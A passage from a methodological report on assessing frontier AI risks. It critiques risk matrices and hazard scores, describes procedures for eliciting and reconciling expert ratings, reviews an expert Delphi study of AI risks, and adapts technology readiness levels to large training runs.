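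Krisper's example of a reversal is more severe than he calculates. A car leaks half a litre of oil a week and an aircraft leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-level scales, the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the aircraft gets 4 and 1, so multiplying gives the car 6 and the aircraft 4. But the aircraft leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26, a nearly eightfold difference. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, which makes the difference only twofold. Adding the ranks gives both a 5, which removes the reversal but leaves a tie.

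When likelihood and consequence levels are multiplied, the direction in which they are numbered can also change how risks rank. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that five of the 30 petroleum papers they examined numbered their levels downwards, with 1 as the worst. Suppose one risk is at level 3 on both of two five-level scales, and another has the lowest likelihood and the highest consequence. They score 9 and 5 in either direction, so the first risk ranks higher if 5 is the worst level, and the second ranks higher if 1 is the worst. If the levels are added instead, both risks score 6 in either direction.

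### What a cell conceals

Grouping risks into bands discards information that no rule for combining levels can recover. When both axes have tenfold bands, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss, a problem called range compression. For example, two risks can both be rated "yellow, 7", with likelihood 4 and consequence 3, when one is a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million and the other is a 9.9 per cent chance of losing $9.9 million. The first has an expected loss of $10,000 and the second about $980,000.

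Compression also misrepresents how much safeguards reduce risk. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, says that matrices are commonly used to re-rate a risk to show that a control has worked. Suppose a cooling failure would cost $50 million. New pumps reduce its chance from 80 to 12 per cent, and the expected loss falls from $40 million to $6 million, but the grade stays red. A small change to the maintenance rota then reduces the chance from 12 to 9 per cent, and the expected loss falls by only another $1.5 million. This turns the grade yellow, so a manager who judged both measures by colour would keep the rota change and drop the pumps.

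### NVIDIA's hazard score

NVIDIA's score of 1 to 64 for each hazard suggests far more resolution than a matrix with three colours. Simkin and colleagues define the score as

frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four terms can be 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for harm that is permanent or instantaneous and for faults that are latent or random, so each pair in brackets can total only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. These ratings can produce 36 different scores, of which 23 are whole numbers and none fall between 48 and 64. In a template for recording the analysis, Simkin and colleagues give the risk of disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of ratings can produce.

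A more serious fault is that severity measures only duration and speed, not how many people a hazard harms or how badly. If a model often garbles customers' names in a database, instantly, permanently, at random and without anyone noticing, the hazard scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A very unlikely leak of a weapon design, equally sudden, lasting and hard to foresee, scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. That is the highest possible score for any hazard with the lowest frequency, however much harm it would do.

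Frequency has a related problem, because a high probability counts for only four times as much as a very low one, and the scheme attaches no percentages to either. Krisper asks of a similar score in engineering whether a hazard becomes less severe just because someone can detect it, and the same question applies to detectability here. Detection helps if there is time to act, but the time available depends on speed of onset, which the formula adds to a different term.

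Simkin and colleagues want engineers to compare relative levels across models and types of risk, and to make trade-offs between them. They don't claim that the exact scores mean much. But these comparisons depend on the order of the scores, which can be badly wrong without a measure of the size of harm.

### The colours that consistency requires

The most influential criticism of matrices concerns the colours themselves. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked when the order of the colours can agree with the order of the underlying risks, taking risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post, explains his three conditions:

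- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in likelihood and consequence cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks get the same colour as far as a grid allows. A cell is yellow only if it lies between red and green cells, or if some of its risks are larger than some red ones and others are smaller than some green ones.

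These conditions determine the colours of most of the table. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, a line of equal risk would pass through the middle of that edge. The line would slope downwards, because a less likely event needs a larger loss to be equally risky. Since the edge is vertical or horizontal, the line would cross it, leaving part of the green cell above the line and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones, which the conditions rule out. Red and green cells can therefore never share an edge, and a matrix needs at least three colours.

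The bottom row also cannot contain a red cell, because it includes events with probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Their expected loss is smaller than that of some events in the green corner. The left column cannot contain a red cell for the same reason, since it includes events with losses arbitrarily close to zero.

Cox's theorem shows that a matrix meeting all three conditions must have a green left column and bottom row, and no red in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom. A three-by-three matrix with three colours therefore has only one valid colouring, with five green cells, three yellow, and one red in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red. Krisper notes that a five-by-five matrix with equal bands has two.

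On a five-level likelihood scale with equal steps, the bottom row covers every chance up to 20 per cent, and this result requires the whole row to be green, including the cell for the worst consequence. If green means "acceptable", managers have agreed in advance to accept a 19 per cent chance of the worst loss on the scale. Colouring that cell red would break weak consistency, so it is better to change the bands. In the data-centre matrix, the bottom row stops at 0.01 per cent.

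The data-centre colours follow the pattern in the theorem. A total of 8 is yellow to satisfy betweenness. If it were red, a 0.99 per cent chance of losing $9.9 million would be green and a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million would be red, though the two are practically the same risk. In the current table, green risks have expected losses of at most $100,000, and red risks have expected losses of at least $1 million.

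Yellow risks, however, have expected losses ranging from $10,000 to $10 million, which overlap with the ranges for both neighbouring colours. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing $10 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $10,000. A 0.9 per cent chance of losing $9 million is green, with an expected loss of $81,000. The matrix follows the rules but still ranks the smaller expected loss higher, an error called a rank reversal. No choice of colours can prevent this, because lines of equal risk slope across the matrix, while its cells have only horizontal and vertical edges.

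Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. Colour cannot rank two risks of the same colour and may wrongly rank two in neighbouring colours, so it is reliable only for pairs of one red and one green risk. If risks were spread evenly over the 25 data-centre cells, of which 15 are green and 3 are red, such pairs would make up 2 × 15/25 × 3/25, or about 14 per cent, of the total. Assessors can rank some of the other pairs by comparing levels instead of colours, since a risk in a higher band on both axes is always larger.

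Glen Alleman, who worked with matrices on a crewed spaceflight programme, objected in the blog's comments that probability and impact are both distributions, so nobody should multiply them as single numbers. On his programme, engineers defined the five levels of each axis in specific technical terms for each class of risk, and a risk board then assessed the cases. The blog's author agreed that Cox's results apply to matrices that represent a formula. The objection is weaker than it seems, though, because the argument about edges needs only a downward-sloping line of equal risk. Any board that would accept a larger loss if it were less likely has such a line, whether or not it writes one down.

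### Worse than tossing a coin

Cox wrote that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose frequency falls as their severity rises, because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

A two-by-two matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose frequency and severity are each measured from 0 to 1 and divided into low and high at 0.5. A risk that is high on one scale and low on the other is rated medium, and a risk that is low on both is rated low. Suppose also that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, and that the size of a risk is its frequency times its severity. A risk with severity 0.6 then has frequency 0.15, so it is rated medium and its size is 0.09. A risk at 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its size is about 0.14. Along this line, medium risks are never larger than 0.125 and low risks are never smaller. The matrix therefore misorders any two risks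 it rates differently, whereas random ordering would be right half the time.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many real lists of risks, because risk managers work hardest to make the worst events rare. They tested the warning on twelve infections that a blood transfusion could transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, with a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. They used logarithmic bands for both and assigned each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000 by judgement.

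The matrix ranked risks better than the theory might suggest, since every medium risk, such as the Epstein-Barr virus with a calculated risk of 90, was larger than every low one. It did compress the range, giving the same "low" rating to risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread. But reversals, in which a smaller risk gets a higher rating, appeared only after the researchers invented four more cases from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with a fitted risk of 10 was rated low.

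Twelve diseases, none of them a "high" or "very high" risk, are a weak test, as Vatanpour and colleagues acknowledge, and fitting a curve to so few points does little to strengthen it. Still, the example suggests that negative correlation is a reason to check a matrix, not proof that it has failed. A developer can plot its own estimates before relying on the colours. If they lie along a line from frequent and mild to rare and severe, most of the differences will be between neighbouring colours, where the ranking is least reliable. If likelihood and severity rise together, the colours will mostly rank the risks correctly.

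### Matrices in practice, and the case for them

Published risk matrices often have faults that a careful designer could avoid. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a library of petroleum papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They kept only those published from 2000 onwards that recommended matrices as best practice and showed one, which left 30 after they removed repeated examples. Most had some red cells that were less risky than some yellow ones. That is a worse fault than the unavoidable overlap at the edges, because whole cells were in the wrong order. None included enough numbers for the researchers to calculate how much its scores distorted the risks.

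They also varied the width of the bands and found that small changes in the limits could greatly change the order of the risks. JPT reports that they could find no published scientific study in which matrices improved decisions. Their sample covers one industry and only papers that promoted the method, so it is better evidence about the advice engineers were getting than about the best a matrix can do.

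Krisper's list is broader, with 24 problems across five phases of an assessment. Four arise in choosing the factors, eight in rating them, four in combining the ratings, six in ranking the results and two in making the decision. The total is a little high, because several entries describe the same loss of information at different points. He acknowledges that some of the problems also affect quantitative methods. A team that overlooks a cause of failure will leave it out of a simulation too, and years may pass before events show whether any forecast was right. He still recommends avoiding matrices altogether and using ranges and probability distributions instead. His research group was developing a quantitative tool of that kind.

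Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices, arguing that they bring some consistency, keep a workshop on track, direct attention to the highest risks and promote discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) replies that critics examined badly designed matrices in isolation, that sensible users don't multiply levels, and that a proper process decides how to spend money in a later step. He also points out that 2 × 2 matrices are uncommon in practice and that rare catastrophes are hard to assess with any method. Like Krisper, he has an interest in the outcome, since his article ends by promoting software for customised matrices.

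Some of this is right. A designer can choose not to multiply, and a matrix that meets Cox's first condition can fairly be used for screening. If the estimates are sound, none of the green risks set aside at the data centres has an expected loss above $100,000, though their combined expected loss may be higher.

Other parts of Talbot's defence are weaker. He says that the colours do not determine how money is spent, but JPT reports that most companies have a policy of mitigating every risk in red. He notes that many successful organisations use matrices, which would be evidence only if unsuccessful ones used them less. When critics complain that ratings cluster in the middle, he replies that most risks worth recording are middling. If so, most risks will be yellow, and the colours will do little to distinguish them. It is plausible that matrices improve discussion, but he concedes that there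 is little research on this.

Better design can remove another fault, which comes from splitting an outcome into exclusive bands. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a forecast that gives moderate, severe and extreme weather a 9 per cent chance each. With a threshold of 10 per cent, this forecast triggers no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate weather is 27 per cent. A second forecast gives moderate weather an 11 per cent chance and the worse kinds none. It triggers a yellow warning, although it is less threatening than the first.

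Taggart and Wilke define each severity band as "this bad or worse". The forecaster picks a likelihood for each band, and the highest colour among the chosen cells sets the warning. A data-centre team could do the same by estimating the chance of losing at least $1 million, at least $10 million and at least $100 million from one fault. Taggart and Wilke have also devised scoring rules that reward forecasters for accurate probabilities once the weather is known. A weather service can use these rules every week, but a frontier AI programme has few comparable events to score.

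The width of the bands remains a problem however the matrix is designed. Halving the bands on a logarithmic scale, from steps of ten to steps of about 3.2, would cut the spread within a cell from a hundredfold to tenfold. But it would also double the number of levels on each axis to ten, making a matrix of a hundred cells, and few assessors could confidently assign a novel risk to one of ten levels.

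An easier improvement is to write the estimates beside the grade. If an engineer puts the chance of a fault at 3 per cent and its cost at $40 million, the cell is yellow, but the expected loss is $1.2 million, more than for the smallest red risks. With the numbers on the sheet, a manager can see that and move the fault up the list. The engineer should give ranges if single figures would suggest too much certainty. An engineer who can't offer even a wide range has little basis for choosing a level either, since every level is itself a range.

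## Getting ratings from people

Every grade in a guideline or a matrix starts as somebody's judgement. Two people with the same evidence may grade a risk differently, because they read the scale differently or because one of them will miss a deadline if the grade is high. Collecting ratings carefully removes some of these differences and shows readers how large the rest are.

### Words and level numbers

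Words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a blog post by eight2late, reports research by Budescu and colleagues in which people's interpretations of such words varied hugely, even when they had specific guidelines on what the words meant. The post gives no sample size or figures, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not of how large it is. A simple precaution is to print the numbers where the rater answers ("unlikely: 1 to 5 per cent") instead of in an appendix.

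Level numbers can mislead too. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with members of the British public, using invented flood risks and the UK National Risk Register's likelihood bands, which increase fivefold at each level.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw the risks in one of three matrices or in a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions about how risks compared, such as which of two flood schemes had reduced a likelihood more. Average scores ranged only from 7.2 to 7.75. A matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right led to slightly higher scores than the text, but an ordinary matrix made no significant difference.

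The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. People who saw 1 to 5 averaged 7.61 out of 18, and those who saw the larger numbers averaged 10.39. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the labels.

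These participants read one or two risks at a time, whereas an engineer has to choose the levels. Even with the better labels, they got more than 40 per cent of the comparisons wrong. Technical training may not help much. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93 per cent correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56 per cent did so when both scales were logarithmic.

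The tenfold bands in the data-centre matrix could therefore be labelled 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Multiplying these labels ranks the cells in the same order as adding levels 1 to 5, so the common practice of multiplying would be harmless. However, the impact levels in the UK register are only ordered, so labelling the top one "625" would imply a ratio that nobody has measured.

### From private ratings to a reported spread

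Suppose five people have to rate the chance that the network between an AI developer's chips will fail at full scale. If they meet and the head of infrastructure starts by saying "about a 2", the others will probably stay close to 2. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, describe how a first estimate constrains later ones even when new information supports a different estimate. Psychologists call this anchoring, which is unrelated to the written anchors on a scale. The first estimate can come from a colleague, a preliminary analysis or the rater's own first impression.

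In the procedure below, raters give their ratings before any discussion. At least one rater should know the system well, and at least one should have no stake in the programme's schedule.

| Step | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Every rater gets the same if–then sentence, period, anchors and evidence | People rating different events |
| First rating | Each rater privately writes a grade and a reason | The pull of the first or most senior voice |
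| Exchange of reasons | The assessor circulates all the grades and reasons without names | Misreadings, and facts that only one person knows |
| Second rating | Each rater privately keeps or changes the grade, and explains any change | Giving in to the majority without a reason |
| Report | The assessor records the middle grade, the lowest and highest, and what the raters still dispute | An average that hides a split |

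In the network example, the first ratings might be 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The 5 comes from an engineer who knows that the supplier has just changed a part. After reading the engineer's reason, the others move to 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the assessor writes "4, range 3 to 5; raters disagree about whether the new part has had enough testing". An average of the first ratings would have been 2.8, with no mention of the part. If the range includes grades that require different actions, the manager should see both grades and record a reason for choosing one.

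The procedure works less well in a small team, where colleagues can often guess who wrote which reason. Circulating the grades also gives people a new number to follow. The explanation for each change therefore matters, because it can show whether someone who moved from 2 to 4 learned something from the new part or just followed the majority.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a larger version of this procedure, the Delphi method, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings. 214 experts completed every round. The later forms contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may have encouraged people to leave them unchanged.

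The experts' written reasons revealed a problem that could not be seen from the ratings alone. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale had no column for harm to them. The researchers told the experts to adapt the human rights column, and the comments showed that they found this difficult. Some said their ratings reflected doubts about the question rather than a view on how important the risk was. The researchers therefore left that risk out of their main charts.

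### How much raters agree

Two raters who mostly choose the middle level will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement and corrects for this. In the invented example below, an engineer on the programme and an outside reviewer separately grade the same 20 risks.

| | Reviewer: low | Reviewer: medium | Reviewer: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Engineer: medium | 1 | 14 | 1 | 16 |
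| Engineer: high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 16 | 2 | 20 |

They agree on 16 risks, or 80 per cent. Now suppose each had given out the same number of lows, mediums and highs at random. Both would say "low" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the risks, "medium" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and "high" for 1 per cent, so chance alone would produce 66 per cent agreement. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

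κ = (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.41.

If both raters had used the three levels equally often, chance agreement would have been 33 per cent, and the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. In this example, agreement is weak at the top of the scale, where grades have the most effect. Between them, the raters called three risks high, but they agreed on only one.

The basic version of kappa treats a low–high disagreement the same as a low–medium one, though weighted versions correct this. No version can detect a mistake that both raters share, so two engineers who trust the same faulty test could reach a kappa of 1.

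Raters seem to favour the middle of a scale. The eight2late post cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, who found that 75 per cent of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. When scores are this crowded, moving one risk from 3 to 4 can take it past a large part of the list. Some of the crowding may arise because, as Talbot argues, most risks worth recording really are middling. A team can test this by asking raters for percentages as well as levels. If many of the percentages for risks at level 3 fall outside that level's band, people are probably choosing 3 because it feels safe.

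People may all favour the middle of a scale and still disagree about which items belong there. Saeri and colleagues asked a panel how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI developers and AI users, were to each risk. The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the combinations of group and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

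The definition of consensus may explain part of this gap. At least 90 per cent of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent had to be exactly on it (the paper's supplement gives this second figure as 50 per cent). When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the second condition is already met or nearly met, whereas a median of 3 is possible with far fewer answers of exactly 3. The first condition is easier to meet when the median is 3, because answers of 2, 3 and 4 all count, while only 4 and 5 count when the median is 5.

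### What a single grade loses

To rate severity, each expert in the Delphi study spread 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, a research group involved in the study, published the anchors the experts used. Catastrophic harm includes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of at least $100 billion. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest severity level among them.

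The panel gave estimates for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding further safeguards specific to AI. The panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm in this scenario was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. In the other scenario, organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and the average estimate stayed above 10 per cent for five risks.

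Two risks show what the distribution adds. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as helping to develop weapons. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. With the five levels scored from 1 to 5, both risks had an average severity of 3.49 under business as usual.

| | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
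|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Mitigation lowered the average severity of each risk in the study by between 0.36 and 0.53 of a level. Rounded to a whole grade, both of these risks would therefore be a 3 before and after mitigation. A manager who saw only the grade would miss the difference between the risks and conclude that mitigation had achieved nothing.

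An average can hide even larger differences. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* illustrates the calculation with a 20 per cent chance of level 1, 30 per cent each for levels 2 and 3, 15 per cent for level 4 and 5 per cent for level 5, which gives an average of 2.55. A risk with a 45 per cent chance of level 2, a 55 per cent chance of level 3 and no chance of anything worse has the same average.

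The financial anchors show how different these two risks are. If typical losses are $100,000 at level 2, $10 million at level 3, $1 billion at level 4 and $1 trillion at level 5, the first risk has an expected loss of about $50 billion, almost all of it from the 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The second has an expected loss of about $5.5 million.

Averaging over experts also loses information. A panel average of 20 per cent could mean that everyone said 20, or that four-fifths said 5 per cent and the rest said 80. For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, but this measures uncertainty in the panel's average, not how far apart the experts were. They describe that spread in words, saying that the experts diverged sharply on how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes. For a safety decision, the lowest and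 highest answers and the reasons behind them would be more useful than a narrow interval around the average.

### Why a panel's estimate is not a frequency

Researchers can measure how often blood transfusions transmit a virus because they have many transfusions to count, but nobody has a set of comparable five-year periods with frontier AI in which to count catastrophes. The 21.5 per cent is an average of beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues stress. A larger panel would narrow the interval around that average, but it would not bring the average closer to the truth if the members shared a mistake.

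The experts may have overestimated the risks. Of 826 experts invited through trackable channels, 163 completed the survey, and other participants volunteered. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The experts also rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030, but these are not directly comparable, because one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths.

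The anchors also affect the result. "Severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The researchers first set the top level to start at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cost more than that each year. They warn that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. A reader may also take "catastrophic" to mean a million deaths when the expert meant a $100 billion loss.

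MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's own web page, presents the results less carefully. One heading states that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, which makes the panel's estimates look like a property of the risks. The page also notes that most established frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable. The panel's answers are a good reason to investigate those risks first, but a regulator that compared them directly with a limit for nuclear plants would be comparing opinions with engineering calculations. It would also be wrong to add the 18 percentages together, because one event could count under several of the risks.

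### Staff who rate their own programme

Most members of the Delphi panel worked outside the companies whose technology they were rating, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. Inside a programme, the people who know most about a risk are often those whom a high rating would hurt. Murphy and Matthews point out that a higher rating may delay deployment or require spending on controls, so teams have a strong incentive to describe risks as manageable. They also warn that a team may gradually accept more risk through a series of small decisions to proceed despite known concerns. For example, a team that has released three models with the same weak safeguard and without an accident may start to call the risk low, although three releases are little evidence about a rare event.

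Insiders can also have an incentive to rate risks too high. A security team that needs a larger budget may gain from a high grade, and a manager may rate schedule risk high to get a later deadline. The assessor should therefore record what each rater stands to gain or lose, instead of assuming that all insiders rate too low.

Murphy and Matthews propose replacing broad judgements with 64 observable factors. Instead of estimating the likelihood of a bias incident, staff would answer narrower questions, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias and whether the application is new. They support the proposal with earlier research on judgement, not a trial of the method. The approach makes false answers easier to catch, but a company can still get a better rating on some factors by knowing less. For example, a company that doesn't look for security incidents will record few of them.

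Outside raters can correct some of the faults in ratings by a developer's own staff. They lose nothing if the release is late, and they can ask to see the test behind a "low" grade and compare the result with the written definition of that grade. They may also notice a hazard that staff have stopped mentioning. But if the developer chooses and pays them, they may be lenient to win the next contract. They also usually know the system less well than its engineers, may share the assumptions of their field, and can't supply evidence that nobody has collected.

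Access to evidence is often the main constraint on ratings. Suppose the staff rate the risk of a safeguard failing as low and an outside reviewer rates it as high. If the staff have seen test results that the reviewer hasn't, the developer can settle much of the disagreement by sharing them. If it refuses, the reviewer should change the rating to "unknown" and name the missing results, because "high" would suggest that someone had found a weakness.

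## Rating novelty

Engineers already have a widely used scale for novelty, the technology readiness level. It runs from 1 to 9 and describes the most realistic conditions in which a technology has worked so far. A low level means high novelty, but whether it also means high technical risk is less clear. The scale also does not distinguish well between frontier training runs.

### The nine levels

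A NASA researcher devised the first readiness scale in 1974, and NASA and the Department of Defense have assessed technologies this way since the 1990s. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the method in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). In condensed form, the levels are:

| Level | What someone has shown |
|---|---|
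| 1 | Basic principles, usually on paper |
| 2 | An idea for applying them |
| 3 | Experiments that support the idea |
| 4 | The main parts work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The main parts work in realistic conditions |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions |
| 7 | A prototype works in the actual conditions of use |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The finished system works in regular use |

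An assessment team first breaks the planned system into parts and picks out the critical technologies. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its performance requirements on time and within budget. For each one, the team compares test reports and other records with the descriptions of the technology readiness levels. GAO wants critical technologies to reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before product development starts.

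These steps leave room for judgement. In *NASA Assessments of Major Projects*, GAO found some subjectivity in how NASA identifies and assesses critical technologies. A team can also overlook them. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 11 programmes on the Department of Defense's fast-track route have started since 2018 without identifying any. One, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, identified its critical technologies only after seven years, and several turned out to be immature.

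GAO also states that a readiness assessment does not assign a risk level. A level 7 technology with no substitute may carry more risk than a level 3 technology that the programme can easily replace.

### Readiness and overruns

GAO made an early case for mature technology in *Best Practices* (1999). Its later guide reproduces the results for four products:

| Product | Readiness at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
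|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Four products are weak evidence, especially as the two that overran were military and the other two were commercial. GAO notes that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace also contributed to its overruns.

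Larger samples gave similar results. In 2006, GAO reported that research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9 per cent in programmes that began with immature technologies, and by 4.8 per cent in those that began with mature ones. A year later, the figures were 32.3 and 2.6 per cent. Only 16 per cent of the systems in the 2007 review had fully mature technologies when development started, so the 2.6 per cent average probably comes from a small number of programmes.

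Other researchers have questioned the link with cost. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) found that technology maturity affected schedule changes but not cost changes. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both. *An Analysis of Science and Technology Program Performance* found that research programmes with mature technologies were less likely to run late but more likely to have above-average cost growth. These programmes also had larger contracts, which may explain some of the extra cost.

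The evidence on delay is more consistent. *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution* reports a correlation between the maturity of the whole system and schedule growth in major defence programmes from 2007 to 2017. In 2020, GAO found that two practices were each associated with about 30 to 40 percentage points less schedule growth: releasing at least 90 per cent of design drawings by a programme's critical design review, and testing an integrated prototype by then.

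GAO's 2026 assessment found that 18 of 40 fast-track programmes started with technologies at level 6 or below. GAO contrasts these with the F-15EX fighter, which started at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an old aircraft, so it was also an easier project.

Most of this research is open to the same objection, that programmes that start with unproven technology are often more ambitious in other ways, and ambition can cause overruns by itself. Low readiness is a good reason to expect delay but a weaker one to expect extra cost. For AI, the result on integrated prototypes may matter most, because a frontier run largely combines parts that already work separately.

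### Adapting the scale to machine learning

The standard levels do not address the risk that a machine-learning model that works on one set of data may fail on another. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposed ten levels, from 0 to 9, with requirements for data and code. Researchers may use a small or artificial sample at level 1, but by level 4 they need real data that represents the intended use. Many projects stall at level 5, when researchers hand them over to product teams.

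A project moves up only after a review, and the reviewers change as it advances. At level 0, review by the head of the laboratory is enough, while engineers from outside the research team join at level 3. Projects can move back down when they need more research, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". A short document, the TRL Card, records the evidence so far. A system gets the level of its lowest-rated part.

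Lavin and colleagues call their approach proven and support it with case studies in fields such as medical diagnosis and particle physics, but they do not compare projects that used the levels with similar projects that didn't.

Later authors have used the proposal mainly as a source for other scales. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) summarises it alongside scales for algorithms, manufacturing and human readiness. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, review several successors that add conditions beyond technical maturity. One defence scale sets minimum standards for alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data. In its case studies, commercial products at level 9 on the standard scale could fall to level 1 on the defence scale.

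Vasquez and colleagues combine Lavin's levels with two other schemes and use a panel of language models to assign a level from a written description. They point out that applying Lavin's scale requires internal records that outsiders rarely see. They therefore treat missing information as neutral, so a project loses marks for data problems only if the description mentions them. That may be fair for the graduate theses on which they tested the system, but a company could improve its level by leaving problems out of its description.

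They also adopt a useful rule from work for the European Commission, which found that only narrow AI applications reach high readiness. If a developer claims that a system can do many things but has shown only a few, the system is given the readiness level that the evidence supports for the broad claim. This rule is relevant to frontier models because developers' claims about them are among the broadest.

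### A frontier training run on the scale

Suppose a developer trained its current model on 20,000 chips for 60 days and now plans to use 100,000 of the same chips for 90 days. The model design, training software and chips are all in regular use, so each is at level 9. Under Lavin's rule, the new run is also at level 9, although nobody has combined these parts at this size.

A larger training run can create problems even when none of its parts is new. If each chip fails on average once every 10,000 days, an old run with 20,000 chips had about two failures a day, and a new run with 100,000 will have about ten. If every failure halts training for half an hour, the daily loss rises from one hour to five. A recovery method that was adequate for the old run may be too slow for the new one.

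An assessor could instead follow GAO's guide, which treats a familiar technology as new if it has to work in different conditions. If using 100,000 chips counts as different conditions, every part drops several readiness levels. But nearly every frontier run goes beyond earlier ones in size or method, so nearly all would get a low readiness level, and the rating would not help anyone choose between two plans. The Department of Energy's technology row has the same problem, because nearly all runs would be rated "high" for "little or no previous use".

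GAO treats satellites as mature at technology readiness level 6, because testing a prototype in space is so hard. AI developers face a similar difficulty, since they can't test a full-size run without paying for one, but lowering the pass mark would only change every run's novelty rating from "high" to "low".

### Four finer questions

A more useful rating covers what is new, how far the plan goes beyond past success, when a failure would show and whether anyone could undo it. The assessor can measure how far each element of the plan goes beyond past success by dividing the compute in the planned run by the compute in the largest run where that element worked. The result is called the extrapolation distance.

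In the example, the old run used 20,000 × 60 = 1.2 million chip-days and the new one will use 9 million, so the distance for the established methods is 7.5. If the developer also wants to use a new training method that it has tried only in a run of 12,000 chip-days, the distance for that method is 750. A trial of 900,000 chip-days would reduce that distance to 10 and use a tenth as much computing as the full run.

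The cut-offs below are proposals. An assessor who lacks a fact records "unknown" and treats it as high.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many elements has the developer never used in a successful frontier run? | None | One | Two or more |
| What is the largest extrapolation distance? | Up to 2 | Above 2 and up to 10 | Above 10, or no earlier run |
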